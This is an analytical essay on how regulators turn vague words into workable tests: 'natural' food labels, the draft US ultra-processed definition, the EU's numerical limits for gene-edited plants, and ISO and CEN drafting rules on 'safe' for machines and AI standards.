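### What shoppers think it means

Consumers Union supported its petition with a telephone survey of more than 1,000 American adults. It asked what "natural" on processed food means now, and what it should mean:

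| Shoppers who say "natural" means | Now | Ideally |
|---|---|---|
| No toxic pesticides | 66% | 86% |
| No artificial ingredients or colours | 66% | 86% |
| No chemicals or artificial materials in processing | 65% | 87% |
| No genetically modified ingredients | 64% | 85% |

The FDA's policy covers only the second row, so most shoppers expected at least one thing that the policy does not promise. But Consumers Union was campaigning for a ban, and people may agree more readily when an interviewer reads out a list of unpleasant substances. The figures in each column are also suspiciously close together, since people with a definition in mind would probably be surer about artificial ingredients than about pesticides. They may have been saying yes to anything that sounded wholesome.

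In *What is Natural?*, a 2021 survey by the International Food Information Council (IFIC), 33% of Americans said they regularly bought food because it was labelled natural. Most considered an "all natural" product healthier than one without the label, even when the nutrition facts were identical.

In *The Meaning of "Natural"* (2005), the psychologist Paul Rozin asked people how natural various things remained after humans had altered them. Their answers depended more on what had been done to a thing than on what it contained. Inserting a gene from another species reduced perceived naturalness most, while domestication, which can change a plant or animal far more, reduced it much less. If shoppers judge food this way, a policy based on contents will keep disappointing them, however clearly the FDA words it.

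### Meat and organic food

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which regulates meat and poultry labels, has had a working definition of "natural" since 1982. According to the Natural Products Association's *Notification of Request for Comments*, a company that wants to use the word has to show that the product contains no artificial or synthetic ingredients and that the product and its ingredients are no more than minimally processed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) abandoned almost the same definition in 1983. Unlike the FTC, the USDA approves or refuses the claim when a company applies to use it, so it does not have to look for violations in shops.

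According to the notice in the Federal Register, the department's policy book explains "minimally processed" mostly through examples. Smoking, roasting, freezing and grinding are acceptable, but chemical bleaching and solvent extraction are not. A company can ask for an exception for one ingredient that does not change the character of the product, but must then name it, as in "all natural ingredients except dextrose". The label must also explain, beside the claim, what "natural" means. A shopper who believes that natural beef comes from cattle raised without antibiotics can at least read that the word refers only to ingredients and processing.

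The rules for "organic" food avoid most of the argument about the product by regulating how farmers and manufacturers make it. Under the USDA's National Organic Program, an independent certifier checks a farm's records and inspects it, normally every year. The rules exclude genetic engineering and most synthetic pesticides, and a processed food needs at least 95% organic ingredients to be labeled "organic". An organic carrot does not have to differ measurably from a conventional one, and the certificate does not establish that it is healthier. Growers still argue about whether crops raised in water without soil should qualify. But farmers can find out before planting whether a method is allowed, while makers of "natural" cereal have no way to check theirs in advance.

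Consumers Union argued that shoppers expect roughly the same things from "natural" food as from "organic" food. If so, producers who use "natural" without defining it get part of the benefit of organic certification without its costs, at the expense of competitors who pay for inspections.

### "No artificial colors"

In February 2026 the FDA changed how it enforces its rule on "no artificial colors" claims without redefining "artificial color". Its regulation defines that term as any colour additive, including one from a plant. Before the change, companies could therefore make the claim only on food with no added colour, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA Notifies Industry of Enforcement Discretion Regarding “No Artificial Colors” Claims* explains. The government wanted companies to replace petroleum-based dyes with colours from natural sources, but the rule prevented companies that switched from using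 the claim to sell their food.

The FDA's *Letter to the Food Industry on “No Artificial Colors” Labeling Claims* (2026) announced "enforcement discretion", meaning that the agency will not act against certain breaches. Companies may now use "no artificial color", "no added artificial color" or "made without artificial food colors" if the food contains none of the dyes on the regulations' list of those that need government certification. An inspector can check this easily by comparing the ingredients with the list.

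"Artificial" now means different things in the regulation and in label claims. The regulation still classes beet powder as an artificial colour, but a yogurt that contains it can say "no artificial colors". That yogurt still cannot be called "natural" under the informal policy, which treats added colour from any source as artificial. The list also probably doesn't fully match what shoppers mean by "artificial". When the FDA wrote the letter, the colours that did not need certification included titanium dioxide, a white pigment made from mineral ore.

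The letter also doesn't settle what happens in court. Skadden's *FDA's New Enforcement Discretion on 'No Artificial Colors' Claims* (2026) warns manufacturers that the letter changes neither the law nor the regulations, and doesn't protect them from state authorities or private lawsuits. A buyer could still argue that the yogurt's label would mislead a reasonable consumer. The letter makes it easy to know what the FDA will do, which is useful, but companies still have to consider what states and private plaintiffs might do.

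### Trying to define "ultra-processed"

The government is now trying to define "ultra-processed", something it avoided doing for "natural". In July 2025 the FDA and USDA asked for help writing a uniform definition, which they said would make research and policy more consistent (*Ultra-Processed Foods; Request for Information*, 2025). The work took longer than expected, and the federal dietary guidelines went ahead with a different phrase, "highly processed", and their own definition (Food Fix, *Trump administration pledges policy to match dietary guidelines*). In July 2026 Donald Prater, the FDA's acting head of food, called the task "challenging" (Zimmerman, *Defining ultraprocessed foods proves 'challenging,' FDA food head says*, 2026). By October more than 100 experts were urging the White House budget office to release the definition (PBS News, *Why experts are pushing RFK Jr. to release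 a federal definition*, 2026).

The US government published a draft definition of ultra-processed foods on 2 December 2026 and gave the public 30 days to comment. Any food with certified colours or non-nutritive sweeteners automatically counts as ultra-processed (Zimmerman, 2026, *Trump admin releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods*). Foods with chemical preservatives, or with added ingredients that change flavour or texture, may also count, with some exemptions.

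This definition uses ingredients as a proxy for industrial processing, and processing as a proxy for harm to health. Either proxy can be wrong. In *Paracelsus Weeps*, the nutrition scientist Klatt (2026) compares two brands of chickpea pasta under NOVA, the classification most researchers use. Both manufacturers grind the chickpeas and press them into shapes, but NOVA places one pasta in its least processed group and the other, which contains pea starch and xanthan gum, in its most processed group. Klatt thinks many of NOVA's problems remain in the federal draft.

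Susan Mayne, a former FDA official, is worried about the second link. Mayne (2026) points out in *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods* that the draft would count yogurt thickened with pectin as ultra-processed, although pectin is a fibre that occurs naturally in citrus fruit. The draft exempts foods that meet the FDA's separate definition of "healthy", but that definition is strict enough to exclude a yogurt with more than 2.5 grams of added sugar. Mayne accepts the broad consensus that people should eat a smaller proportion of ultra-processed food, but she objects that evidence about whole diets does not show whether a particular yogurt is bad for them.

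In its announcement, the government acknowledged that the draft "does not decide that foods meeting the proposed definition are harmful". According to Ibrahim (2026), in *RFK Jr. finally defined 'ultra-processed' foods*, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. presented the definition as a common tool for scientists. But Kennedy also said it could inform labels on the front of packages. A rough category may be good enough for research as long as every team uses the same one, but on a package, shoppers would read it as a warning about the food. Mayne expects a compulsory label to face years of litigation, because the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies print such statements.

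### Was it a mistake to leave "natural" open?

There is a reasonable case for leaving "natural" undefined, as the FDA did. A shopper misled by "all natural" usually loses a little money and can buy something else next time. The general ban on misleading labels still applies, and the FDA has sent warning letters about the worst cases. Courts have rejected some of the more far-fetched complaints. Companies that want to make a more precise claim can get organic certification. To define the term, the FDA would also have had to choose between the positions of the Sugar Association, the grocery manufacturers and Consumers Union on a question that food science could not answer. The difficulty of defining "ultra-processed" suggests that the FDA was right to expect that "natural" would be hard to define.

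Even so, the evidence suggests that the FDA mostly shifted the cost of interpreting "natural" to others. Kaplow's reasoning about rules and standards most clearly favours setting a fixed test when a term covers many similar cases, and "natural" appears on thousands of similar products. Instead, companies paid lawyers to guess what a court would say, and courts ruled on about one label at a time. In the Wesson settlement, very little of the money would have reached the people who bought the oil. Leaving the term undefined was easier to defend in 1993 than after 2010, when judges had begun to ask for a definition and the agency could see how the disputes were developing.

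A formal definition would probably have helped companies more than shoppers. If the FDA had made its informal policy a binding regulation and stated that foods labeled "natural" could contain genetically modified ingredients, many of the lawsuits would have ended. But the 64% of people who thought "natural" ruled out such ingredients would still have been wrong. The USDA's requirement to explain the word on the label deals with that problem more directly, and the FDA could have adopted it without deciding what counts as natural.

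The experience with food labels applies fairly well to advertising claims about AI products. If an advertisement calls a voice assistant "natural" or a companion app "human-like", a regulator can ask what ordinary buyers would take the word to mean and whether the product fits that meaning. Most misled buyers can cancel their subscription and get a refund. A company that wants to avoid disputes can state what it means beside the claim, for example that listeners in a named test could not tell the voice from a recording of a person.

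The reasonable-consumer test is much less suited to deciding when to release an AI model, because it works after a product is on sale and measures beliefs. A developer cannot learn from public beliefs about the word "safe" whether a model can help someone attack a hospital's computers. The patients may never have seen the developer's advertising, and a refund would not help them. For some claims, the test is useful but not enough. A developer that advertises a children's chatbot as "safe" makes a promise to the parents who pay for it, and a court can judge that promise like any other, but somebody also needs to test the chatbot before a child uses it.

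## Replacing "natural" with countable limits: gene-edited plants

The FDA could leave "natural" undefined on food labels, but EU law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) relied on a similar word. Nobody may grow or sell a GMO in the EU without authorisation, and whether an organism counts as a GMO depends on whether the change in its DNA occurs naturally. Gene editing made that definition hard to apply. DNA is a long sequence of four chemical letters, called *nucleotides*, and tools such as CRISPR let breeders change chosen letters in a plant. The result can be identical to a change that arose by chance in a field. In 2026 the EU adopted a new test for such plants, which mostly counts the changes.

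### A definition by process

A *definition by process* depends on how a thing was made, and a *definition by product* depends on what it is like now. Directive 2001/18, the EU's main law on releasing GMOs, defines a GMO as an organism whose genetic material has changed in a way that "does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". For decades, breeders had exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals and kept any useful mutants. Those changes did not come from mating or natural recombination either, but the crops were already being grown, so the directive exempts *mutagenesis*, the deliberate causing of mutations.

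Gene editing also causes mutations, so breeders could claim the same exemption. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and several other groups went to court over this, and the French judges referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In July 2018, the Court decided (Case C-528/16) that the exemption covered only older methods with a long safety record, not mutagenesis techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001.

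As a result, a breeder could bombard seeds with gamma rays, cause hundreds of unknown mutations and sell the offspring without a GMO authorisation, while a breeder who changed one known DNA letter with CRISPR needed the full procedure. This distinction makes sense if the law is meant to be cautious about unfamiliar methods, because a long record of use is evidence of safety and gene editing did not have one. It makes much less sense if the law is meant to find the riskier plants. The French court had worried that new techniques would produce changes "at a rate out of all proportion" to natural ones. Schulman, Hartung and colleagues (2025), in *Proposed EU NGT legislation in light of plant genetic variation*, answer that the older methods cause far more changes than the new ones.

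### Why a laboratory cannot check the method

Suppose one breeder uses CRISPR to edit a single letter in a tomato gene, and another finds the same change in a tomato from an old seed collection. A laboratory that knows where to look can detect the change in both plants, but it cannot tell which one was edited. The European network of official GMO laboratories reached this conclusion in 2023, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). Tests work better for *transgenic* plants, which carry DNA from a species they could not have crossed with. Such DNA, for example a bacterial gene in maize, is strong evidence of engineering.

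After the 2018 judgment, each of the two tomatoes still had a definite legal status, but an inspector could determine it only from records. Organic certification also relies on records, and farmers provide them because they want the certificate. A company that reports an edit, however, faces a long and expensive authorisation. Importers may also buy grain from countries where nobody has to record how breeders made it. A definition based on process therefore works only when the people who know the process have a reason to disclose it.

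### What the new regulation counts

The new Regulation 2026/1388 entered into force on 16 July 2026 and applies from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants stay under the old rules, according to the European Commission. The regulation covers plants made by two techniques. *Targeted mutagenesis* changes a plant's DNA at chosen places. *Cisgenesis* inserts DNA from the same species or from one that breeders can cross with it, even if the cross needs laboratory help, such as rescuing embryos that would otherwise die. Lawmakers call all the DNA available in this way the "gene pool for conventional breeding purposes". Transgenic plants remain under the old law.

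A plant made by either technique is exempt from GMO law if it is equivalent to a conventional plant and has neither of two excluded traits. The regulation calls exempt plants category 1 and the rest category 2. Category 2 plants still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. Annex I gives the operational definition of equivalence:

1. **Targeted mutagenesis.** Each change is a substitution or insertion of no more than 20 nucleotides, or a deletion of any number. There are no more than three such changes in each protein-coding sequence, the part of a gene that specifies a protein. Changes in introns, which the cell cuts out before it makes the protein, and in regulatory sequences, which control when a gene is active, do not count towards the three.
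2. **Cisgenesis.** Each change inserts a continuous sequence from the gene pool, replaces some of the plant's own DNA with such a sequence, or flips or moves a continuous stretch of the plant's own DNA. The changes must also either produce a combination of sequences that already occurs in the gene pool or leave the plant's own genes uninterrupted. They may do both.
3. **Total.** The plant has no more than 20 changes of all these types per *monoploid genome*, which is one basic set of chromosomes.

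The following invented cases show where the lines fall, assuming that the plant has no other changes and no excluded trait:

| Change | Exempt? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a newly designed sequence of 20 letters | Yes | It is exactly at the limit |
| Insert a newly designed sequence of 21 letters | No | It is one letter too long and does not come from the gene pool |
| Insert a gene of 3,000 letters from a wild relative, between two genes | Yes | Cisgenesis has no length limit |
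| Insert the same gene into the middle of another gene | Usually no | It interrupts a gene, so the result must already occur in the gene pool |
| Delete 50,000 letters | Yes | Deletions have no length limit |
| Change four separate letters in one protein-coding sequence | No | The limit is three |
| Change three letters there and four in an intron | Yes | The four do not count towards the three |

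The 21-letter insertion fails although a gene more than a hundred times as long passes, because length matters only for sequences that breeders could not have obtained by crossing. A breeder who found the same 21 letters somewhere in the tomato's gene pool could probably present the insertion as cisgenesis, provided it did not interrupt a gene. Annex I also doesn't specify how far apart two changes must be to count separately, so someone might describe the 21 letters as an insertion of 20 next to an insertion of one. An authority would probably reject that, but it would have to rely on the purpose of the rule.

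### Counting the copies

The Commission's 2023 proposal allowed 20 changes in any plant. The adopted limit rises with the number of chromosome sets, and according to the preamble it should be proportionate to that number. Barley is *diploid*, with two sets, one from each parent, which gives a limit of 40 changes for the whole plant (2 × 20). Bread wheat is *hexaploid*, with six sets, two from each of three ancestral species, which gives 120 (6 × 20). When Spain suggested the idea, Meunier (2023) did the same multiplication and objected to it in *Scientific manipulations, a basis of the future GMO/NGT law?*, an article for a French group critical of GMOs.

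It is less clear what counts as one change. Breeders usually want a line that passes a trait on reliably, so they make sure that an edit is present on both matching chromosomes. That could count as one change at one site or as two changes, one on each copy. The answer decides some cases:

| Plant, with each edit on both copies | Limit | Counting sites | Counting copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barley edited at 20 sites | 40 | 20, passes | 40, passes |
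| Barley edited at 25 sites | 40 | 25, passes | 50, fails |
| Wheat edited at 60 sites | 120 | 60, passes | 120, passes |
| Wheat edited at 75 sites | 120 | 75, passes | 150, fails |

The table assumes that the edits are spread evenly over wheat's three ancestral genomes. "Per monoploid genome" fits the stricter count better, since a barley line edited at 25 sites has 25 changes in each set of chromosomes. But Annex I leaves the question open. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* describes a common understanding of the criteria as essential. The Commission plans to adopt detailed rules in early 2028 on how breeders show compliance, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) will add guidance. A breeder who starts a wheat project now has to guess which count applies, even though a numerical threshold should make guessing unnecessary.

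If breeders cross exempt plants with each other by ordinary methods, the offspring are also exempt, without another count of their edits. A breeder could start with three barley lines, each edited at 20 different sites, and combine them over several generations into one exempt line with 60 edited sites. A laboratory that made the same 60 edits at once would have to apply for an authorisation, however the authority counted the copies, even though nobody could tell the two lines apart by their DNA.

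The new test depends partly on how a plant was produced, although EU Transition Pathways, an EU website for industry, describes it as a test of final genetic characteristics and not of production method. The technique decides whether the regulation applies at all, and a plant's ancestry can decide its category. Lawmakers exempted the offspring because crossing is itself conventional breeding and rechecking every new variety would be expensive. But the exemption brings back some of the difficulty of defining plants by how they were produced.

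### Where the numbers came from

The European Commission's *Rationale for the equivalence criteria in Annex I* (2023) drew on 90 studies of mutations in plants to identify the types, sizes and numbers of changes that happen without gene editing. Deletions ranged from one DNA letter to several hundred thousand, so Commission staff set no limit on their size. Insertions of more or less random sequence were usually shorter than ten letters but sometimes reached about fifty. Staff set the limit for insertions at 20 letters and applied it to substitutions as well, because a substitution amounts to a deletion plus an insertion.

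They also justified 20 by citing a calculation from the Commission's research centre that a random sequence must be 19 to 21 letters long to be unique in a crop's genome. A shorter sequence might therefore already exist somewhere in the plant and be part of its natural diversity.

Simple arithmetic gives this argument little support. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences of 20 DNA letters. The faba bean genome, one of the largest of any crop, has about 13 billion letters. If they were in random order, a particular 20-letter sequence would have only a 1% to 2% chance of appearing in it. Only a sequence of about 17 letters or fewer could be expected to appear.

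Schulman and colleagues point out that real genomes are not random, and that the report cited for the calculation mentions only unpublished results from rice. They propose a far higher limit of about 400 letters, based on a study of real genomes. But that study measured how long a piece of a genome must be to be nearly always unique within it, not whether a newly designed sequence already exists. Schulman and colleagues also use a genome length a thousand times too large in their own calculation for the faba bean. Uniqueness therefore doesn't justify either number very well. Their other suggestion, a limit of 150 letters, has a clearer purpose. Proteins shorter than about 50 building blocks rarely fold into a working shape, and each block takes three letters, so the limit would separate small changes from the addition of a whole new protein.

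The limit on the number of changes depends on which ordinary plant serves as the reference case. The French food safety agency, ANSES, noticed that the proposal never defined a conventional plant. In ANSES's *Plants derived from new genomic techniques* (2023), it also asked for limits that depend on genome size, especially for plants with many chromosome sets. Schulman and colleagues wanted the same adjustment, although they thought the limits too strict and ANSES thought them poorly justified. The possible comparisons give very different numbers:

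| Comparison | Differences | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A maize seedling and its parents | 20 to 30 new mutations | EFSA |
| Plants grown from seeds treated with radiation or chemicals | Typically 30 to 100 | European Commission |
| Barley treated with a common mutation-causing chemical | 7,500 to 20,000 | Schulman and colleagues |
| A lentil line and pooled inbred lines | About 735,000 insertions and deletions | Schulman and colleagues |

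EFSA's figure comes from *Scientific opinion on the ANSES analysis of Annex I* (Mullins, Bresson and colleagues, 2024), which the authority's GMO panel wrote at the European Parliament's request. The panel called the limit of 20 a "risk management decision" but considered it conservative given the scientific evidence. It is very conservative compared with the other rows of the table, and Schulman and colleagues conclude that the limit should be higher. However, varieties differ in hundreds of thousands of places because they have accumulated mutations over many generations, whereas gene editing can make 20 changes in one step. Sequencing cannot settle whether that difference matters, because the answer depends on why people care about equivalence.

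The phrase "could also occur naturally" does not distinguish possible changes from likely ones, and a plant can have an ordinary number of mutations in an improbable combination. It is ordinary for a maize seedling to have 20 new mutations, but very unlikely that they would be the 20 a breeder wanted. At a rate of one mutation per 100 million DNA letters per generation, the top of the range EFSA gives, the chance of two chosen letters both mutating in the same seedling is about 1 in 10 quadrillion. Breeders could still produce a plant with 20 chosen mutations by collecting them one at a time and combining them by crossing, but this might take longer than a career.

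Commission staff partly acknowledged this. They set the limit at 20, below the 30 to 100 mutations they had found in treated plants, to exclude complex combinations that conventional breeding would be unlikely to produce. Their example was low-gluten wheat for people with coeliac disease. In one Chinese wheat variety, Schulman and colleagues report, 28 gluten genes carry a total of 202 short segments that can trigger the disease. Rewriting all 202 would exceed both the limit of 120 and the limit of three per protein-coding sequence. A breeder could instead disable each of the 28 genes with one deletion, which would probably pass, but the flour might bake badly. The limits therefore favour removing genes over repairing them. If breeders cannot produce the repaired wheat conventionally, it is correct to classify it as not equivalent, however harmless and useful to patients it may be.

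### Two traits that fail at any count

Annex II excludes plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance. If the breeder intended either trait, the plant needs an authorisation even if only one letter of its DNA has changed. Parliament insisted on these exclusions, according to naturalsciences.ch's *New regulation in the EU*.

The reasons for these exclusions concern farming rather than DNA. Farmers who rely on one herbicide can end up with resistant weeds or spray more, and insecticidal plants can harm pollinators. According to the preamble, the herbicide problem arises "regardless of the breeding technique". European farmers already grow herbicide-tolerant sunflowers, which breeders developed from tolerant wild plants found in a Kansas field. If a company made the same change by gene editing, its sunflower would be equivalent under Annex I but would still need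 an authorisation that the existing one does not.

That is inconsistent if the regulation's only purpose is to treat equivalent plants alike. It is easier to defend as a policy choice, because lawmakers wanted fewer pesticides and did not want a faster route to market for crops that might increase their use. Seed World's *EU NGT Regulation*, an opinion article in the seed trade press, calls the exclusion blunt because it leaves no room for a crop that farmers could manage responsibly. That is a fair criticism of its breadth, but putting the exclusion in its own annex was good drafting. Lawmakers could have achieved a similar effect by lowering the limits in Annex I until most herbicide-tolerant plants failed, but that would have made a policy on pesticides look like a finding about genetics.

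The word "intended" makes the exclusion harder to check. Breeders have to declare that they did not intend either trait and provide evidence linking the DNA changes to the traits they wanted. If the word is read literally, a plant that tolerates a herbicide by accident could remain exempt, while a plant with the same DNA could not if its breeder intended that tolerance.

Lawmakers left one dispute about process unresolved. Organic farmers may not use any edited plants, including exempt ones, and the only reason given in the preamble is that their compatibility with organic principles "requires further consideration". Seed from exempt plants must be labelled "NGT-1" so that growers can avoid it, but food made from the crop needs no such label. Two people who disagree about whether an edited tomato is natural can therefore both partly accept the rules, because one can grow it without a GMO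 authorisation and the other can buy organic tomatoes. Shoppers who object to gene editing but cannot afford organic food will find edited crops much harder to avoid.

### Do the limits track risk?

In ANSES's *Scientific analysis of Annex I to the proposal for a Regulation* (2024), the agency's biotechnology experts objected that the thresholds had no scientific basis in terms of risk. A plant's risk does not rise in proportion to the number of changes, and the effect of an insertion does not depend on its length. Changing one DNA letter can disable a gene, while a long insertion elsewhere may have no effect. The experts also saw no justification for accepting every deletion without considering what the lost DNA did. *The Potential of NGTs to Overcome Constraints in Plant Breeding* adds that the location of a change matters at least as much as its type and size.

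EFSA's panel (Mullins and colleagues) agreed that the effect of a genetic change cannot be judged from its size alone, but answered that this is also true of conventional breeding. It added that the criteria are "not meant to define levels of risk", only to identify plants equivalent to conventional ones. In earlier work, the panel had found no additional hazards from gene editing.

The exemption needs a further step, though, because it removes a risk assessment. The argument behind it runs roughly as follows:

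1. Society accepts conventionally bred plants without a GMO risk assessment.
2. Edited plants that meet the criteria have changes of similar types, sizes and numbers.
3. Plants with similar changes have similar risks.
4. Edited plants that meet the criteria therefore do not need the assessment either.

The third step is the crucial one, and the Commission's staff relied on it when they decided not to study the effects of the mutations. ANSES's experts replied that it "has no scientific justification". The step is hard to deny when two plants have identical changes, since the same DNA in the same variety should have the same effects. It is much weaker when the changes are only similar in type and number. For example, two plants can each have one deletion, but the deletion in one may remove a gene that keeps its level of natural toxins low.

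However, conventional breeding carries the same danger. Around 1970, American authorities withdrew the Lenape potato, a product of conventional crossing, because it contained too much of a natural toxin. On the evidence EFSA's panel reviewed, exempt plants as a group are unlikely to be more dangerous than new conventional varieties as a group. This supports treating the two groups alike, but not calling a particular exempt plant safe. The comparison also depends on gene editors making roughly the same sorts of change as conventional breeders. As gene editors get better at making 20 chosen changes at once, the two groups may become less alike even if the counts stay the same.

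Food from an exempt plant still needs a separate risk assessment if its composition has changed enough to affect its nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances. Authorities can also use emergency powers against a dangerous food or seed, as they can with conventional crops. These protections answer part of ANSES's objection, because they depend on what is in the food. They are less useful against harm to wild plants or insects, which may appear only after years of planting.

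Seed World makes much the same complaint as ANSES, that counting DNA letters does not measure risk, but concludes that the limits should be looser. ANSES's experts wanted the criteria to consider the plant's characteristics and possible risks. Looser limits would exempt more plants that conventional breeding could not realistically produce, while assessing traits would bring back much of the work that the exemption is supposed to save. Anyone writing a rule that counted the altered numbers in an AI model would face the same choice.

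The regulation lets the Commission revise Annex I when scientists learn more about the changes that occur naturally or in conventional breeding. The Commission has to publish its evidence and show that plants meeting the revised criteria would still be similar to conventional plants in their changes and potential risks. New sequencing data could therefore raise the limits. Evidence that a type of small edit was dangerous would fit this procedure less well, because the edit might still occur in nature.

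### Substantial equivalence

Regulators had argued about a similar idea for thirty years. In 1993 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, proposed assessing a new food by comparing it with an existing one. If the two were *substantially equivalent*, regulators could treat them the same way on safety. In practice, companies compared the amounts of nutrients, known toxins and other substances in a modified crop with those in the conventional version.

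In *Beyond 'substantial equivalence'* (*Nature*, 1999), Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer objected that nobody had defined how different a food could be before it stopped being equivalent. They called substantial equivalence "a commercial and political judgement masquerading as if it were scientific", and argued that it discouraged the biological and toxicological tests that might have revealed harm. One of their examples was a soybean modified to survive the herbicide glyphosate. The company had analysed beans from unsprayed plants, although farmers would spray their crops and spraying was known to alter the chemistry of soybeans.

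Defenders replied that substantial equivalence was only a way to organise an assessment, so that regulators could concentrate on the differences. Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards body, agreed in its 2003 guideline, which described the concept as a starting point and not a safety assessment in itself. This was a concession to the critics, because regulators could no longer end an assessment with a finding of equivalence.

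Annex I answers the objection about vagueness by limiting how much a plant may differ, but it does not answer the objection about testing. Under the Codex guideline, a comparison helps regulators decide what to test, while under the EU regulation a finding of equivalence ends the GMO procedure before anyone assesses the plant's risks. The EU also compares DNA rather than the food's composition, which makes the test quicker and possible before field trials, but DNA is a less direct indicator of harm.

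### England and the United States

England kept a phrase close to the one the EU replaced with numerical limits. Under the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023, a plant is "precision bred" if every feature that modern biotechnology has introduced into its genome could have resulted from traditional processes. The Act does not limit the length of insertions or the number of changes. Developers submit evidence, and an expert committee advises ministers on doubtful cases. The system for plants took effect in November 2025.

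England has in effect kept a term that a committee must interpret, while the EU has written a fixed test. The English committee could accept a 21-letter insertion if the developer showed that a similar one had arisen in a field, and it could reject a combination of 20 edits that no breeder could plausibly assemble. EU officials have less freedom to do either. But an English developer has to predict the committee's judgement, while one in the EU can check most cases by counting the changes in the plant's DNA sequence.

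The United States uses a similar phrase for labels. A 2016 law requires companies to disclose "bioengineered" food, which contains genetic material modified with laboratory DNA techniques in a way that conventional breeding could not achieve and that does not occur in nature. Disclosure has been compulsory since 2022. Because a food must meet conditions on both process and product, many gene-edited foods need no disclosure even though they were modified in a laboratory.

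The Department of Agriculture (USDA) had also exempted highly refined foods, such as sugar and oil from modified crops, if tests could not detect the modified DNA. In October 2025 a federal appeals court held that this exemption was wrong. The law covers food that *contains* modified material, and a substance can be present in amounts too small to detect. A detection limit is convenient for inspectors, but by using one the USDA had changed the meaning of "contains" to "contains a detectable amount".

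The USDA tried even narrower limits than the EU's in its rules on permission to plant crops. Its 2020 SECURE rule exempted plants with a single genetic change of certain types that conventional breeding could also produce. These included a substitution of one DNA letter, the changes left when a plant repairs a cut in its DNA without a template, and the introduction of a gene known from the plant's own gene pool. In 2024 the department extended the exemptions to some plants with several changes.

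In December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the whole rule because the department had not adequately justified the exemptions. This restored the older regulations, which apply mainly when a developer has used DNA from a plant pest, or has used a pest such as the bacterium *Agrobacterium* to insert the new genes. An edited plant can fall outside them if its developer avoided such organisms, however many DNA letters were changed. The rule that was struck down was meant to compare edited plants with conventional ones, while the older regulations depend largely on which laboratory tools the developer used.

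## Writing "safe" into a technical standard

The EU regulation on gene-edited plants uses the conventionally bred plant as its reference, and breeders can count how far a new plant differs from it. Committees writing standards for machines or AI systems often have no such reference for "safe", so ISO and IEC publish instructions on how to handle the word. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, applies to any standard that deals with safety, including standards for software.

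### From "safe" to "tolerable"

Guide 51 defines safety in steps. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people encounter the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether they can then avoid or limit the harm. *Safety* is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and *tolerable risk* is the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society".

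By this definition, a chainsaw can be safe even though it will injure some users. A product can also stop being safe without changing. Most people accepted cars without seat belts in 1950, but few would accept a new car without them today. ISO and IEC ask committees to review the tolerable level, particularly when new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable.

The guide is less helpful about how to find that level. It lists factors that can determine a tolerable risk, including society's values, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and cost-effectiveness. These can conflict. For example, a guard that prevents one amputation a year might double the price of a saw. The guide doesn't rank the factors for such cases or give a method for finding out what society's values are.

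It also contains a looser definition. To correct the public's belief that "safe" means free from all hazards, ISO and IEC explain that the word means protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". That leaves out a hazard that is very unlikely but could kill thousands of people, although few societies would tolerate it. Some of the worst outcomes people fear from AI are of this kind, so a drafter should use the formal definition.

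ISO and IEC recommend avoiding "safe" where it adds no information and naming the objective instead. A "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant floor-covering", and a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet". "Slip resistant" is the better replacement because it names the hazard, so a tester knows to measure friction. "Protective helmet" still doesn't specify whether the helmet protects against falling bricks, electric shocks or both.

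### Requirements that someone can verify

A floor covering described as "slip resistant" also needs a test for that property. The current ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2 (2021), which set the drafting rules for international standards, allow only requirements that can be objectively verified. CEN-CENELEC's *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal* applies the same rule to harmonised standards and forbids phrases such as "sufficiently strong" and "of adequate strength" because they are subjective.

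Guide 51 gives the example of a vehicle's brakes. A standard should require a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h to stop within a stated number of metres, and should preferably not prescribe how to build the brakes. The same approach works for some AI products. Suppose a committee is writing a standard for fall detectors, sensors that alert a carer when an older person living alone falls over. It might go through three drafts:

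1. "The detector shall be safe." Nobody can verify this.
2. "The detector shall reliably alert a carer to falls." This names the objective, but "reliably" is as subjective as "sufficiently strong".
3. "The detector shall send an alert within 60 seconds for at least 96 of 100 staged falls in a furnished room of 20 square metres, using the procedure in Annex A."

A laboratory can check the third version, but staging more falls won't show whether the number should be 96 or 99. Guide 51 suggests that committees record a brief rationale for their decisions. That would let a later committee see whether the earlier one chose 96 because no detector did better at the time or because it considered four missed falls in 100 tolerable.

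The committee can leave the choice of number to the standard's users. According to ISO/IEC, the critical issue for drafters is whether the committee or those users will assess the risks. A committee can assess them when it knows the product and its hazards. If a standard covers many different products, each manufacturer has to assess the risks of its own, as medical device manufacturers do under ISO 14971. The European committee on AI left the assessment to the companies.

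### The draft standard on AI risk management

Under the EU AI Act, a *provider* is, roughly, whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who judges or what level is acceptable. CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard to help providers comply with the article, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026). The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard, which becomes "EN" when finished.

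The May 2026 draft describes a process that covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For a fall detector, it would go roughly as follows:

1. **Acceptability criteria.** The provider decides how much risk it will accept from each hazard and from the product as a whole.
2. **Hazards.** It describes the detector's intended purpose and any misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as a user hanging a towel over the sensor. It then works out how these could lead to harm.
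3. **Estimation.** It estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be.
4. **Evaluation.** It compares the estimates with its criteria.
5. **Control.** It reduces the risks that are too high, following an order of priority. In Guide 51 that order is a safer design first, then protective devices, then instructions, because users may ignore instructions.
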